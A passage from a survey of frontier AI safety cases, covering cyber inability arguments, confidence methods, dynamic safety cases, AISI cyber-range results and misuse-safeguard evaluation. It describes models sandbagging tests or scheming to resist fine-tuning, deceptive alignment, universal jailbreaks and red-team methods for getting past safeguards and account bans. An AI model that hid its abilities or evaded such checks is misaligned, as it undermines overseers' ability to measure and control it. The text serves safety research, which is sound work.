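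Goemans and colleagues say that how hard the testers must try depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but for a sophisticated one the testers should use the best methods available, including giving the model tools and fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of solved tasks). The testers should keep improving the set-up on a separate group of practice tasks until extra effort brings little benefit. The GPT-4o result is a reason for caution about the lower standard, because the changes that tripled the model's score were simple, and a non-expert could download an agent that someone else had built.

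As evidence of adequate effort, the developer documents the elicitation process and has outsiders review the report and transcripts. It can also show that it followed published guidelines, passed an audit of its internal processes and monitored public leaderboards for new techniques.

One defeater is that people who find a better technique may keep it to themselves. The other is that a nation state may have a private collection of vulnerabilities to train the model on. Goemans and colleagues respond by recommending thresholds conservative enough that a modest improvement after release does not make the model dangerous. If the developer in the invented example had set the threshold at half the apprentices' score, which is 7, its AI would have failed.

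Fine-tuning is also the main evidence against sandbagging. If a model has been hiding an ability, training it on examples of success should reveal it. Goemans and colleagues thought a scheming model could resist such training only after a sudden, large jump in capability. Developers can look for such jumps by tracking how ability grows from smaller to larger models in the same family. The defeater is that a scheming model resists the training anyway.

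Fine-tuning could also fail if the examples show a method that the model cannot learn, while the model has another method that the testers never thought of.

Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could sandbag. They also considered sandbagging less relevant to a safety case about misuse, but did not explain why. A model that hid its hacking ability only during tests could still help an attacker after release.

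### Gaps in the argument

The decision to test the easiest risk models first depends on the assumption that a system that fails easy tasks will also fail hard ones. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet results mostly fit this assumption. The model solved 90% of the non-expert tasks, 36% of the apprentice-level tasks and none of the three tasks rated harder. But there were exceptions, since it failed about three non-expert tasks and solved five apprentice-level ones.

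Tasks that are easy for people can also be hard for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that over 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa" in a set of word puzzles, while the models missed them more than 92% of the time. Word puzzles are very different from hacking, but a developer who orders hacking tasks by human difficulty could be misled in the same way. A model might fail a simple task because it cannot operate a web page and still find a subtle flaw in a long program, so it would be safer to test some hard tasks as well.

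In the part of the template about novel attacks, the developer claims that the system poses no risk of such attacks, but the evidence shows at most that someone would notice an attack and withdraw the system, so this is not really an inability argument. Barrett and colleagues tried to fill the gap with an illustrative argument. The developer would claim that it can detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days, that no new type of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, and that attacks using AI would be no worse.

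Barrett and colleagues found serious problems with their own version. Attackers try to avoid detection, and some have exploited vulnerabilities unnoticed for long periods. A company might also hesitate to shut down its model when real money is at stake, even if it did so promptly in a drill. The developer should then assess the remaining risk, which is hard to do for an attack that nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that society can withstand an attack that monitoring misses. Goemans and colleagues reply that earlier language models had not led to novel attacks, which is some reassurance about similar models but much less about more capable ones.

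Three of the side-claims about completeness have no evidence behind them: those about the types of attack, the adequacy of the proxy tasks and the causes of under-elicitation. The one about proxy tasks is that a suite is adequate if its tasks and thresholds are adequate. The invented example contradicts this, because a suite with perfect tasks and thresholds could still have too few tasks to distinguish a non-expert with AI from an apprentice. Goemans and colleagues admit the general problem and call this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

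The template also lacks a threshold for acceptable risk. It has capability thresholds, such as the apprentice's score, but no argument that a model becomes unacceptably dangerous only at that score. The choice of the easiest risk models also depends on an unstated judgment about acceptable risk. Raising a complete novice to the level of a technical non-expert would take less capability than the example does, and a developer could exclude that risk model only by deciding that the resulting harm is acceptable. UK AISI replied that governments, including the UK's, had agreed in Seoul to develop thresholds together and that this work was still under way.

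Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of uplift covers skill but not the scale or number of attacks, and they call for one that includes volume. If an apprentice who used to attack ten companies a month can attack a thousand with an AI but is no more skilled, there is no uplift under the current definition, although the total harm could be a hundred times greater.

The template also does not cover an AI that carries out attacks on its own initiative. In some of the tests the AI works alone, but only to measure what a human attacker could do with it. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered autonomous attacks speculative, and suggested extending the template if the concern became more pressing. Models soon became much better at hacking, and AISI recorded the first successes on expert-level tasks in 2025.

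Even for the risks it covers, the template contains only yes-or-no claims. A developer who is 60% sure that its tasks are realistic would write the same sentence as one who is 99% sure. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims, which Barrett and colleagues attempted in February 2025. The template also leaves its eight defeaters unresolved. It includes suggested remedies for some of them, but in a complete safety case the developer would have to explain how it had dealt with each one.

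UK AISI thought the argument was good enough for systems with low capabilities. It warned that confidence should fall as a system's scores approach a threshold, because small doubts about the tasks, the threshold or sandbagging can then change the conclusion. In the invented example, the AI solved 8 tasks, so six more from better elicitation were enough to bring it to 14 and overturn the result. If it had solved none, six more would still have left it far below 14.

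UK AISI expected that even an argument based on safeguards would rely partly on inability, since the developer would have to show that the system could not cause harm intentionally. A full safety case would also need evidence about the developer, including its safety culture and staff training. UK AISI asked organisations to try templates like this one on real systems, and offered to work with any developer that did.

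## Use in company decisions and the list of open problems, February 2025

The cyber template showed what part of a safety case might look like, but not how a company would use one. The institute addressed that question on 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks by that summit. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025), a post on the institute's blog, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues counted more than eleven published frameworks and proposed safety cases as a way to apply them to particular models. The post introduced a longer paper from the institute, *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025).

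"Scalable" means that the approach should work for both current models and much more capable ones, as UK AISI had written in November. A company could keep the same format and change the argument, for example by replacing an inability argument with a control argument. The format doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a sound argument. Buhl and colleagues said in their October 2024 paper that companies could already write rudimentary safety cases from their existing frameworks, but that cases for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs.

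### Writer, red team and decision-maker

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a loop between a writer, a red team and a decision-maker. The writer sends the safety case to the red team, which in this role attacks the argument rather than the model. The red team either returns the case with feedback or approves it and passes it to the decision-maker, who either returns it with feedback or accepts it and acts on it. Buhl and colleagues give three examples of how a company might use the result.

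One use of a safety case is to check, before release, that an upcoming system meets the commitments in the developer's safety framework. The developer writes the case and could send it to a third party for red-teaming.

In another example, an engineering team is deciding whether to fine-tune a model to refuse requests about how to steal money from a bank. If the company has been developing a safety case alongside the model, the engineers can look up what depends on that refusal. The refusal might add nothing to the argument if the case relies on inability, but if it relies on safeguards, a claim higher up might fail without the refusal.

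The last example begins after release, when someone posts a jailbreak on social media. The response team checks whether the safety case from the time of release covers this possibility. If the writer assumed that some jailbreaks would become public and argued that account bans would limit the damage, the team can check whether the bans are working. If the writer assumed that no jailbreak would spread, the company has lost part of its argument and needs better safeguards.

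Buhl, Hilton and colleagues thought safety cases would at first be most useful for decisions inside companies. Companies might later share them with third parties or publish them in some form, as they already do with model cards, which describe a model and its test results.

The red team is there partly because writing a safety case might bias the writer. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has objected that asking researchers to write one would harm their judgement by putting them "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* quotes this objection and another of his, that safety cases would probably have only a small effect on what companies do, especially the less responsible ones.

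Barrett and colleagues answer the first objection by comparing the writer to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does little harm because a prosecutor is equally one-sided in the other direction. They recommend three rounds of criticism: by the writing team, by experts elsewhere in the company, and by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. As evidence that outsiders notice different things, they cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. But a red team that sees only what the developer chooses to show it, shortly before a launch date, is in a much weaker position than a prosecutor, who can call witnesses and appeal to a judge.

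The loop does not resolve Greenblatt's second objection, because the decision-maker still works for the company. It also does not limit how often a writer can resubmit a case, so a writer could keep revising until the reviewers run out of time.

### Safety cases and the Seoul commitments

Hilton and colleagues argue that safety cases would help companies to fulfil the promises they made in Seoul. Five of the eight commitments have a clear counterpart in a safety case:

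| Seoul commitment | What a safety case could contribute |
|---|---|
| I. Assess a model's risks throughout its life cycle | Risk models and test results, with reasons to think that the list of risks is complete |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model has crossed them | An argument that the tests would detect a crossing |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | An argument that the safeguards work on this particular model |
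| IV. Follow a set process if a model reaches a threshold, and do not release it if the risk stays too high | A rule for stopping: without a convincing case, the company does not release the model |
| VII. Report publicly, and give trusted bodies the sensitive details | A document that the company can publish in part and share confidentially in full |

Safety cases help least with the second commitment. A safety case can include a defence of a threshold, but the company still has to choose the threshold, and it can choose one that its model is sure to pass.

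A month before the institute's paper, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) had proposed a closer connection between safety cases and companies' frameworks. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, wanted companies to commit in their frameworks to writing safety cases at set milestones in development and deployment. Companies would then use the content of each case, and their confidence in it, to decide which safety measures to adopt and how to revise the framework. For example, a company that could not explain in its safety case why a model just below a threshold is safe would have to change the threshold.

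### Stating the claim and choosing a notation

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues accept that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system. The institute's list of open problems covers methodology, implementation and technical questions about machine learning. The institute hoped to solve many of them by writing sketches and templates. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a member of the institute's alignment team described breaking a safety case down into its assumptions, then turning each one into a precise theoretical statement or a clean test that many researchers can work on in parallel.

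The first methodological problem is how precise to make the top-level claim. A vague claim lets the developer and the reviewer disagree about what would make it false, but no available test can establish a precise limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues describe two strategies. A developer can claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all, with little confidence in the argument, or that the probability of damage above a stated sum is no more than some percentage, perhaps with more confidence. They lean towards the second because a number in the claim makes the developer design the system and the argument to meet it.

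Feakins and colleagues ask which harms the claim should cover and who decides. They point out that training a model towards a badly specified goal is a known hazard, but that some writers on AI count only harms that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It is unclear whether the same fault counts as a hazard only above that threshold. They suggest borrowing a British standard, under which the owner of a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" and can stop when the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This avoids a fixed limit on risk, but the owner still has to estimate how much risk each extra precaution would remove.

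The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies' frameworks still define risk tiers and thresholds differently. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) had to supply their own definition of "severe harm" because DeepMind's published case did not give one.

The choice of notation affects which gaps a reviewer can see. Feakins and colleagues criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. CAE allows this, so the dispute is partly about notation. But when Barrett and colleagues expanded the same part of the template, they added a side-claim to every such step, and the side-claims exposed new doubts, including the one about shutdown drills.

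Feakins and colleagues prefer Goal Structuring Notation, and cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of all British military aircraft had a safety case written in it. Their example for a frontier model covers two hazards, deceptive alignment (where a model only appears to share its developers' goals) and help with weapons of mass destruction. Under each hazard, they list separate controls for development, deployment and the period afterwards. The example shows that the notation can represent controls across a model's whole life, but not that reviewers find more mistakes with it than with CAE. An experiment could test whether they do by giving two groups of reviewers the same flawed argument in different notations.

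### How much confidence a safety case can give

The problem of confidence received the most detailed treatment. Barrett and colleagues studied it in February 2025 using the cyber template. They belonged to a taskforce run by the non-profit Arcadia Impact, and Buhl and Hilton advised them. They chose Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which has three stages. The writer first builds an argument in which every step is logically valid and strong evidence supports every claim at the bottom. Then writers and critics look for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, someone decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

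A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, even if other claims have high probabilities. The cyber template has eight open defeaters, so it does not support its top-level claim until a developer resolves them all.

In the first stage, the reviewer has to judge how much each piece of evidence adds. For a claim C and a first piece of evidence E₁, a second piece E₂ multiplies confidence in the claim by

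P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The numerator is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, given what the reviewer already knows. The denominator is its probability whether or not the claim is true. New evidence helps most when the reviewer would not have expected it without assuming the claim is true.

Suppose a model has failed one hacking test and a reviewer is 60% sure that it is harmless. A second, very similar test adds almost nothing, because the model was likely to fail it anyway. If the reviewer puts the chance of a second failure at 95% for a harmless model and 93% overall, that failure raises confidence only to 61%. The result of a trial with human attackers is harder to predict. If the reviewer puts the chance of a reassuring result at 90% for a harmless model but only 60% overall, that result raises confidence to 90%. A developer with a limited budget therefore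 gains more from a different kind of test than from a similar one.

Next, the reviewer has to combine confidence in many claims into one figure. Consider a safety case with ten claims, all of which must be true, and a reviewer who is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, so that learning whether one is true gives no information about the others, the reviewer can multiply the probabilities:

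0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Ten claims that each look solid give only 60% confidence in the conclusion. Assurance 2.0 calls this the product method.

Its other method is to add up the doubts. Ten doubts of 5% make 50%, so confidence in the conclusion is at least

1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50.

This is the worst case, in which no two claims are ever false together, so each doubt is a separate way for the argument to fail. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the second gives a valid lower limit without it. If the ten claims are always true or false together, confidence stays at 95%. The reviewer's figures are therefore compatible with any confidence in the conclusion from 50% to 95%, depending on how the claims are related. To be 95% sure of the conclusion by either method, the reviewer would have to be about 99.5% sure of every claim.

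Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for a small part of their expanded template, the argument that a developer could detect a novel kind of attack and take its AI offline within seven days. The argument has seven elements: three claims about how fast the company would act, a side-claim for each about the evidence, and a side-claim about how the three fit together. They gave the elements invented probabilities between 60% and 90%. The product method gave about 17%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the other method gave a minimum of zero.

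Reaching 95% confidence in this fragment alone would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven elements. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be very hard, since one of the elements is a forecast of whether executives would switch off a product. A full safety case would contain many more elements, and 95% might still be far too low for a catastrophic risk.

The low totals come partly from the method. If a writer replaces one vague claim with five precise ones, the calculation includes five doubts instead of one, so a more careful safety case can score lower. Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such corrections are subjective and make cases harder to compare.

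A developer can also support a claim with several different sub-arguments, as Barrett and colleagues suggest. If a reviewer is 80% confident in each of two independent arguments, and either would be enough alone, the chance that both fail is 4%, so confidence in the claim rises to 96%. But real arguments about AI may not be independent. In Balesni and colleagues' scheming paper, all three core arguments assume that the model did not sandbag its tests. If that assumption is false, all three can fail at once.

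### Where the probabilities come from

To choose the input numbers, Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which experts forecast separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They had no panel of human experts, so they used fifty instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in roles such as economist or policy analyst. The instances had up to five rounds to agree.

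They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Calibration is a limited test, because a forecaster can be well calibrated by staying near the average without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The panel did give less extreme answers than the humans.

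The panel then estimated the probability that each of the cyber template's eight defeaters was correct. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave the eighth, that a scheming model resists fine-tuning, 19%. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the answers varied by only four to seven percentage points. They valued this reproducibility, but fifty copies of one model can all make the same mistake. They expected developers to use human experts for the time being, perhaps with help from AI.

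Other research gives little support for precise figures. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety case practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one positively. They also cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that some of these methods produce implausible results and that their inventors seldom tested them in experiments. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the numbers only for comparisons, and Barrett and colleagues came to the same conclusion.

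One such comparison is which defeater to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would begin with those that threaten the logic of the argument or could force a major redesign. They rank the rest by this score, in which each quantity runs from 0 to 1 and a team can add its own weights:

(probability that the defeater is correct + confidence gained if it is wrong) / effort to investigate.

In their example, the doubt that a company might fail to notice an attack scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. The doubt that managers would ignore the shutdown plan scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team starts with detection. One flaw in the formula is that it adds a defeater's probability to the gain in confidence, so a likely defeater can rank high even if it hardly affects the conclusion. Even with no gain in confidence, the first doubt would score 1.25 and still rank first. Barrett and colleagues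 noticed that the probabilities were about ten times larger than the gains, and advised teams to test how much the ranking depends on the weights.

They also recommend presenting the result to an executive with little technical knowledge in a diagram that separately rates the evidence, the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. The accompanying text should give the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety, because people take more risks when they read "90% safe" than when they read "10% dangerous".

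They mainly recommended that developers assess confidence with methods like Assurance 2.0 as their models become more dangerous, that someone write standard guidelines for this, and that people outside the company help look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case. They thought this search would improve a safety case even if nobody trusted the final percentage. In the main text of the 2026 review, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues graded the evidence with words such as "weak" and "moderate" instead of giving point estimates. They explained that the probabilities were too subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped.

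### Whether test results can be trusted

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues also list how far arguments and evaluations generalise as an open question. An argument that is sound for one model may fail for its successor, which might have new tools or a different training method. The developer can reuse a template's structure but has to check each side-claim again. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a pattern in which the developer argues that a new version is as safe as the previous one. This saves work if little has changed. Over many versions, however, small increases in risk could add up even though each comparison looks acceptable, so the developer would also need to compare the latest version with the original.

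A test result may also fail to predict behaviour in real use. Researchers cannot observe the real harm they want to predict, so they have few chances to check how well their test tasks predict it. In the 2026 review, for example, the reviewers thought the evidence moderately supported claims about the model's performance on the test tasks, but only weakly supported claims about its abilities once deployed.

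Elicitation is one of the technical machine learning problems. A model may fail a task because of the testers' methods, so testers can establish a minimum for its ability much more easily than the maximum that an inability argument needs. Later work has mostly shown how large the gap between the two can be. AISI found in 2026 that agents solved some cyber tasks only with at least 10 million tokens, so a developer must now justify its token budget as well as its prompts and tools. No budget can be justified permanently, because attackers may be able to afford a larger one next year.

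Sandbagging is harder still, because a model that cannot do a task and a model that is hiding its ability can produce the same score. The institute and its partners tested ways to tell them apart in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a model on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

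For an inability argument, the developer does not need to know whether the model was sandbagging if it can rely on the score after training. The result supports the cyber template's use of fine-tuning as evidence against sandbagging, but only for models that researchers had trained to underperform.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the list also includes a question from Hilton and colleagues about how far current training methods give models an incentive to deceive. If developers could answer it, they could support a safety case with evidence about how they made the model, and rely less on tests that the model might be able to manipulate.

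### Keeping a safety case current

Many implementation problems come from change. The engineers and the response team in the institute's examples can use a safety case only if it describes the current model. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues called for research on when and how developers should update their cases after release. In May 2025, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* listed several ways a case can go out of date: people may discover new jailbreaks, new routes to harm may appear, and the non-AI steps of an attack may become easier.

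Two months before the institute's February paper, *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for keeping a safety case up to date. In other industries, companies usually finish a safety case before deployment and seldom revise it afterwards, because revising it by hand is slow. Cârlan and colleagues wanted to automate part of that work with two techniques from autonomous vehicle development.

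One is the checkable safety argument, in which the writer links the parts of the argument to the records and system descriptions they depend on, so that software can detect when these no longer agree. For instance, if a developer tested one version of a model and then released an updated one, the software would flag that the evidence in the safety case came from the old version.

The other technique is the safety performance indicator, which the autonomous vehicle standard UL 4600 recommends. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, staff know which claim is in doubt and can trace the larger claims that depend on it.

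Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a safety case template for offensive cyber capabilities. The invented hacking study, in which non-experts with the AI solved 8 tasks and apprentices without it solved 14, shows how an indicator could work in such a case. The developer might choose as its indicator the best score non-experts can reach with any known version of the AI, and set the alarm at 11. Some months after release, someone publishes a better hacking agent built on the same model. The developer repeats the study and the score rises to 12. This is still below the apprentices' 14, but the alarm gives the developer time to add safeguards or restrict access before the claim becomes false.

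This works only if the company repeats the study. A human trial is expensive, so a company would probably track automated scores between trials and have to argue that these scores rise early enough to signal a change in human performance. Indicators also cover only the dangers that someone thought to measure. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of the argument remains especially important for the most severe risks, since a company cannot wait for a catastrophe to show that a claim was wrong.

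The idea is more advanced in narrower uses of AI. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published research, describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case relies partly on a monitor that detects inputs unlike its training data. It also describes a programme that monitors medical imaging AI across several hospitals and clinics and sends cases to clinical administrators when performance falls. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes updating confidence in the safety argument while a machine learning system is running. These systems have defined tasks, so their operators can specify in advance what counts as failure, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model has to guess which of its many uses to monitor.

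Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI mostly defend a finished model. They credit Hilton and colleagues with discussing steps during development, but object to the suggestion of a separate "pretraining safety case" for the first and largest stage of training. Decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next, and separate cases could hide this. However, companies have to decide whether to start training before they know how the model will turn out. A single case that the company extends at each stage would show how the stages affect each other and still inform the decision to start training, provided that reviewers reopen the earlier parts when later tests contradict them.

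They also read the paper as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for systems with low capabilities, and argue that the opposite may be true. The less anyone understands a powerful model, the more its safety depends on whether staff notice a warning and managers act on it. A dynamic safety case depends on staff and managers in the same way, since software can report that a claim has failed but the company still has to decide whether to withdraw the model.

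## Arguments for models that can do harm: misuse safeguards, 2025 to 2026

The cyber template works only for a model that is bad at hacking, and the best models improved quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, their success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from below 9% in late 2023 to about 50% two years later. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience.

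Models also became able to work alone for longer. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. In early 2023, models could complete hacking tasks of less than ten minutes half the time. By mid-2025, they had the same success rate on tasks of more than an hour. AISI estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, which is almost a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold in a year, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

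### Attacks on simulated networks

Real attacks require many steps in the right order, so a single task represents them poorly. AISI therefore also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In 2025 models still did badly on them. On one nine-stage range, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two.

A harder range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version was also the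 first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Of these ranges, Cooling Tower is the closest to critical national infrastructure, the target in the cyber template's example.

The Last Ones is weakly defended, and its builders planted a route for the attacker to find, so a developer could still have argued that a model would fail against a properly protected network. AISI tested that argument with Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has strong security controls and no planted route. AISI spent five months designing and building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, had no login details for the network, and was told only to gain administrative control of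 the company's research systems.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

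*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76% on this network, by the Wilson interval, and do not establish the rate on any other network.

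*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the test's limitations. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, one of the standard Windows protections was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI thought that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

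### What is left of the inability argument

In the worked example by Goemans and colleagues, the lowest threshold is the apprentice's score, and the developer claims that a technical non-expert using an AI without safeguards scores below it. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, so the results are directly relevant to that claim. Both Astra models typically broke into the network without human help in less than two days, for less than half of the non-expert's $1,000 budget.

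AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the test does not strictly refute the claim. But the developer has the burden of proof, and would have to show that a non-expert who sets such a model running is a worse hacker than an apprentice. It is hard to imagine a test that would show this. The developer could point out that a real company has staff who respond to attacks, but that would be an argument about the victims' defences rather than the model's inability.

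OpenAI did not claim inability for these models either. In its safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first said it could not rule out this level for Astra, then rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch. A developer could still use the template for a much weaker model. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy would not be enough evidence of inability, because a model can fail on a hardened network and still be much better than an apprentice.

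It was also becoming harder to argue that models were unable to contribute to harm in biology. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (95% interval, 2.8 to 7.9). A workable protocol is only one step towards a weapon, but the result, unlike those from the cyber ranges, is direct evidence that models make people more capable.

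Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the most difficulty making a safety case. They cannot base it on misuse safeguards because they cannot ban users, monitor requests or withdraw the model, and users can easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In its open-weight study, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February 2026 on individual hacking tasks and those from November 2025 on cyber ranges. It was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

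If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warned that its measurements do not show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026. If open-weight models do repeat them, their developers could use neither the inability argument nor one based on safeguards. They would have to argue that society can withstand the misuse, for example because defenders have already used AI to find and fix the flaws attackers would exploit.

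### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

A developer that keeps control of its model can argue that safeguards stop people from misusing it, but it cannot plausibly claim that they are unbreakable. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested, though the effort required varied widely. An expert needed ten minutes to break one leading system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another released six months later. The level of protection depended on how much work the developer had put into its safeguards, and more capable models were not generally better protected.

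A developer could therefore argue that getting past its safeguards takes more effort than most attackers would make. To support such a claim, it needs a fair way to measure the effort and decide whether it is enough. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in February 2025, proposes five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which harm they should prevent and how skilled and well resourced the attackers are.
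2. Describe the safeguards that are meant to achieve it.
3. Gather evidence on whether they are sufficient, for example by having a red team attack them.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release, when far more people will be looking for weaknesses.
5. Justify the conclusion that the evidence and the plan are enough.

Stating the requirement first makes it harder for a developer to run its tests and then pick a requirement that the results meet. AISI consulted AI developers on the process, which it intended to suit many kinds of misuse. However, the steps are general, so a developer cannot use them to judge whether seven hours of expert effort is a lot or a little.

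In May 2025 Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, Jonah Weinbaum, Robert Kirk of AISI and three colleagues tried to answer that question in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. AISI introduced it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The safety case follows all five steps for an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Users reach the assistant through the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor them.

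### Measuring the effort to get past safeguards

The imaginary developer combines several safeguards. It trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and separate AI classifiers check users' messages and the assistant's replies. Users have to prove their identity. The developer bans those who keep making suspicious requests, and it reports the worst cases to the police. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers to resist newly discovered jailbreaks.

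Experts on the threat first write a set of requests that a novice would need to make along one route to harm. Red team members then try to get the assistant to fulfil them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same assistant without safeguards). For each red team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. It then combines the curves and extends them to estimate how long larger numbers of requests would take.

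Account bans would interrupt this test and make the results erratic, so the developer measures their effect separately. In the main test, the developer lets red-team members keep their accounts, but tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their totals. A second red team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts despite the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the red team cannot try.

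The result is useful only if the red team is at least as good as the attackers. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them bonuses for success and replace the weakest performers. The contractors should own no shares in the company, because shareholders might profit from a successful release. A public competition would add people with different ideas, paid only for the requests they get fulfilled. Both groups can attempt the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, whereas an attacker needs particular answers at particular times.

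### From hours of effort to risk

The developer next has to estimate how many attackers would be put off by the extra time. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues do this with an uplift model, which compares the annual risk in three situations: without the assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with a guarded one. In each situation A, the risk is

R(A) = a × D × ∫ p_A(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from each success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend on an attempt, and p_A(t) is the probability that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral gives the average chance of success across short and long attempts.

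Safeguards enter the model as lost time. Suppose a novice needs r answers and can use Q of them per day, so the work takes r/Q days with an unguarded assistant. If getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. The developer compares the added risk, R(guarded) − R(none), with a threshold.

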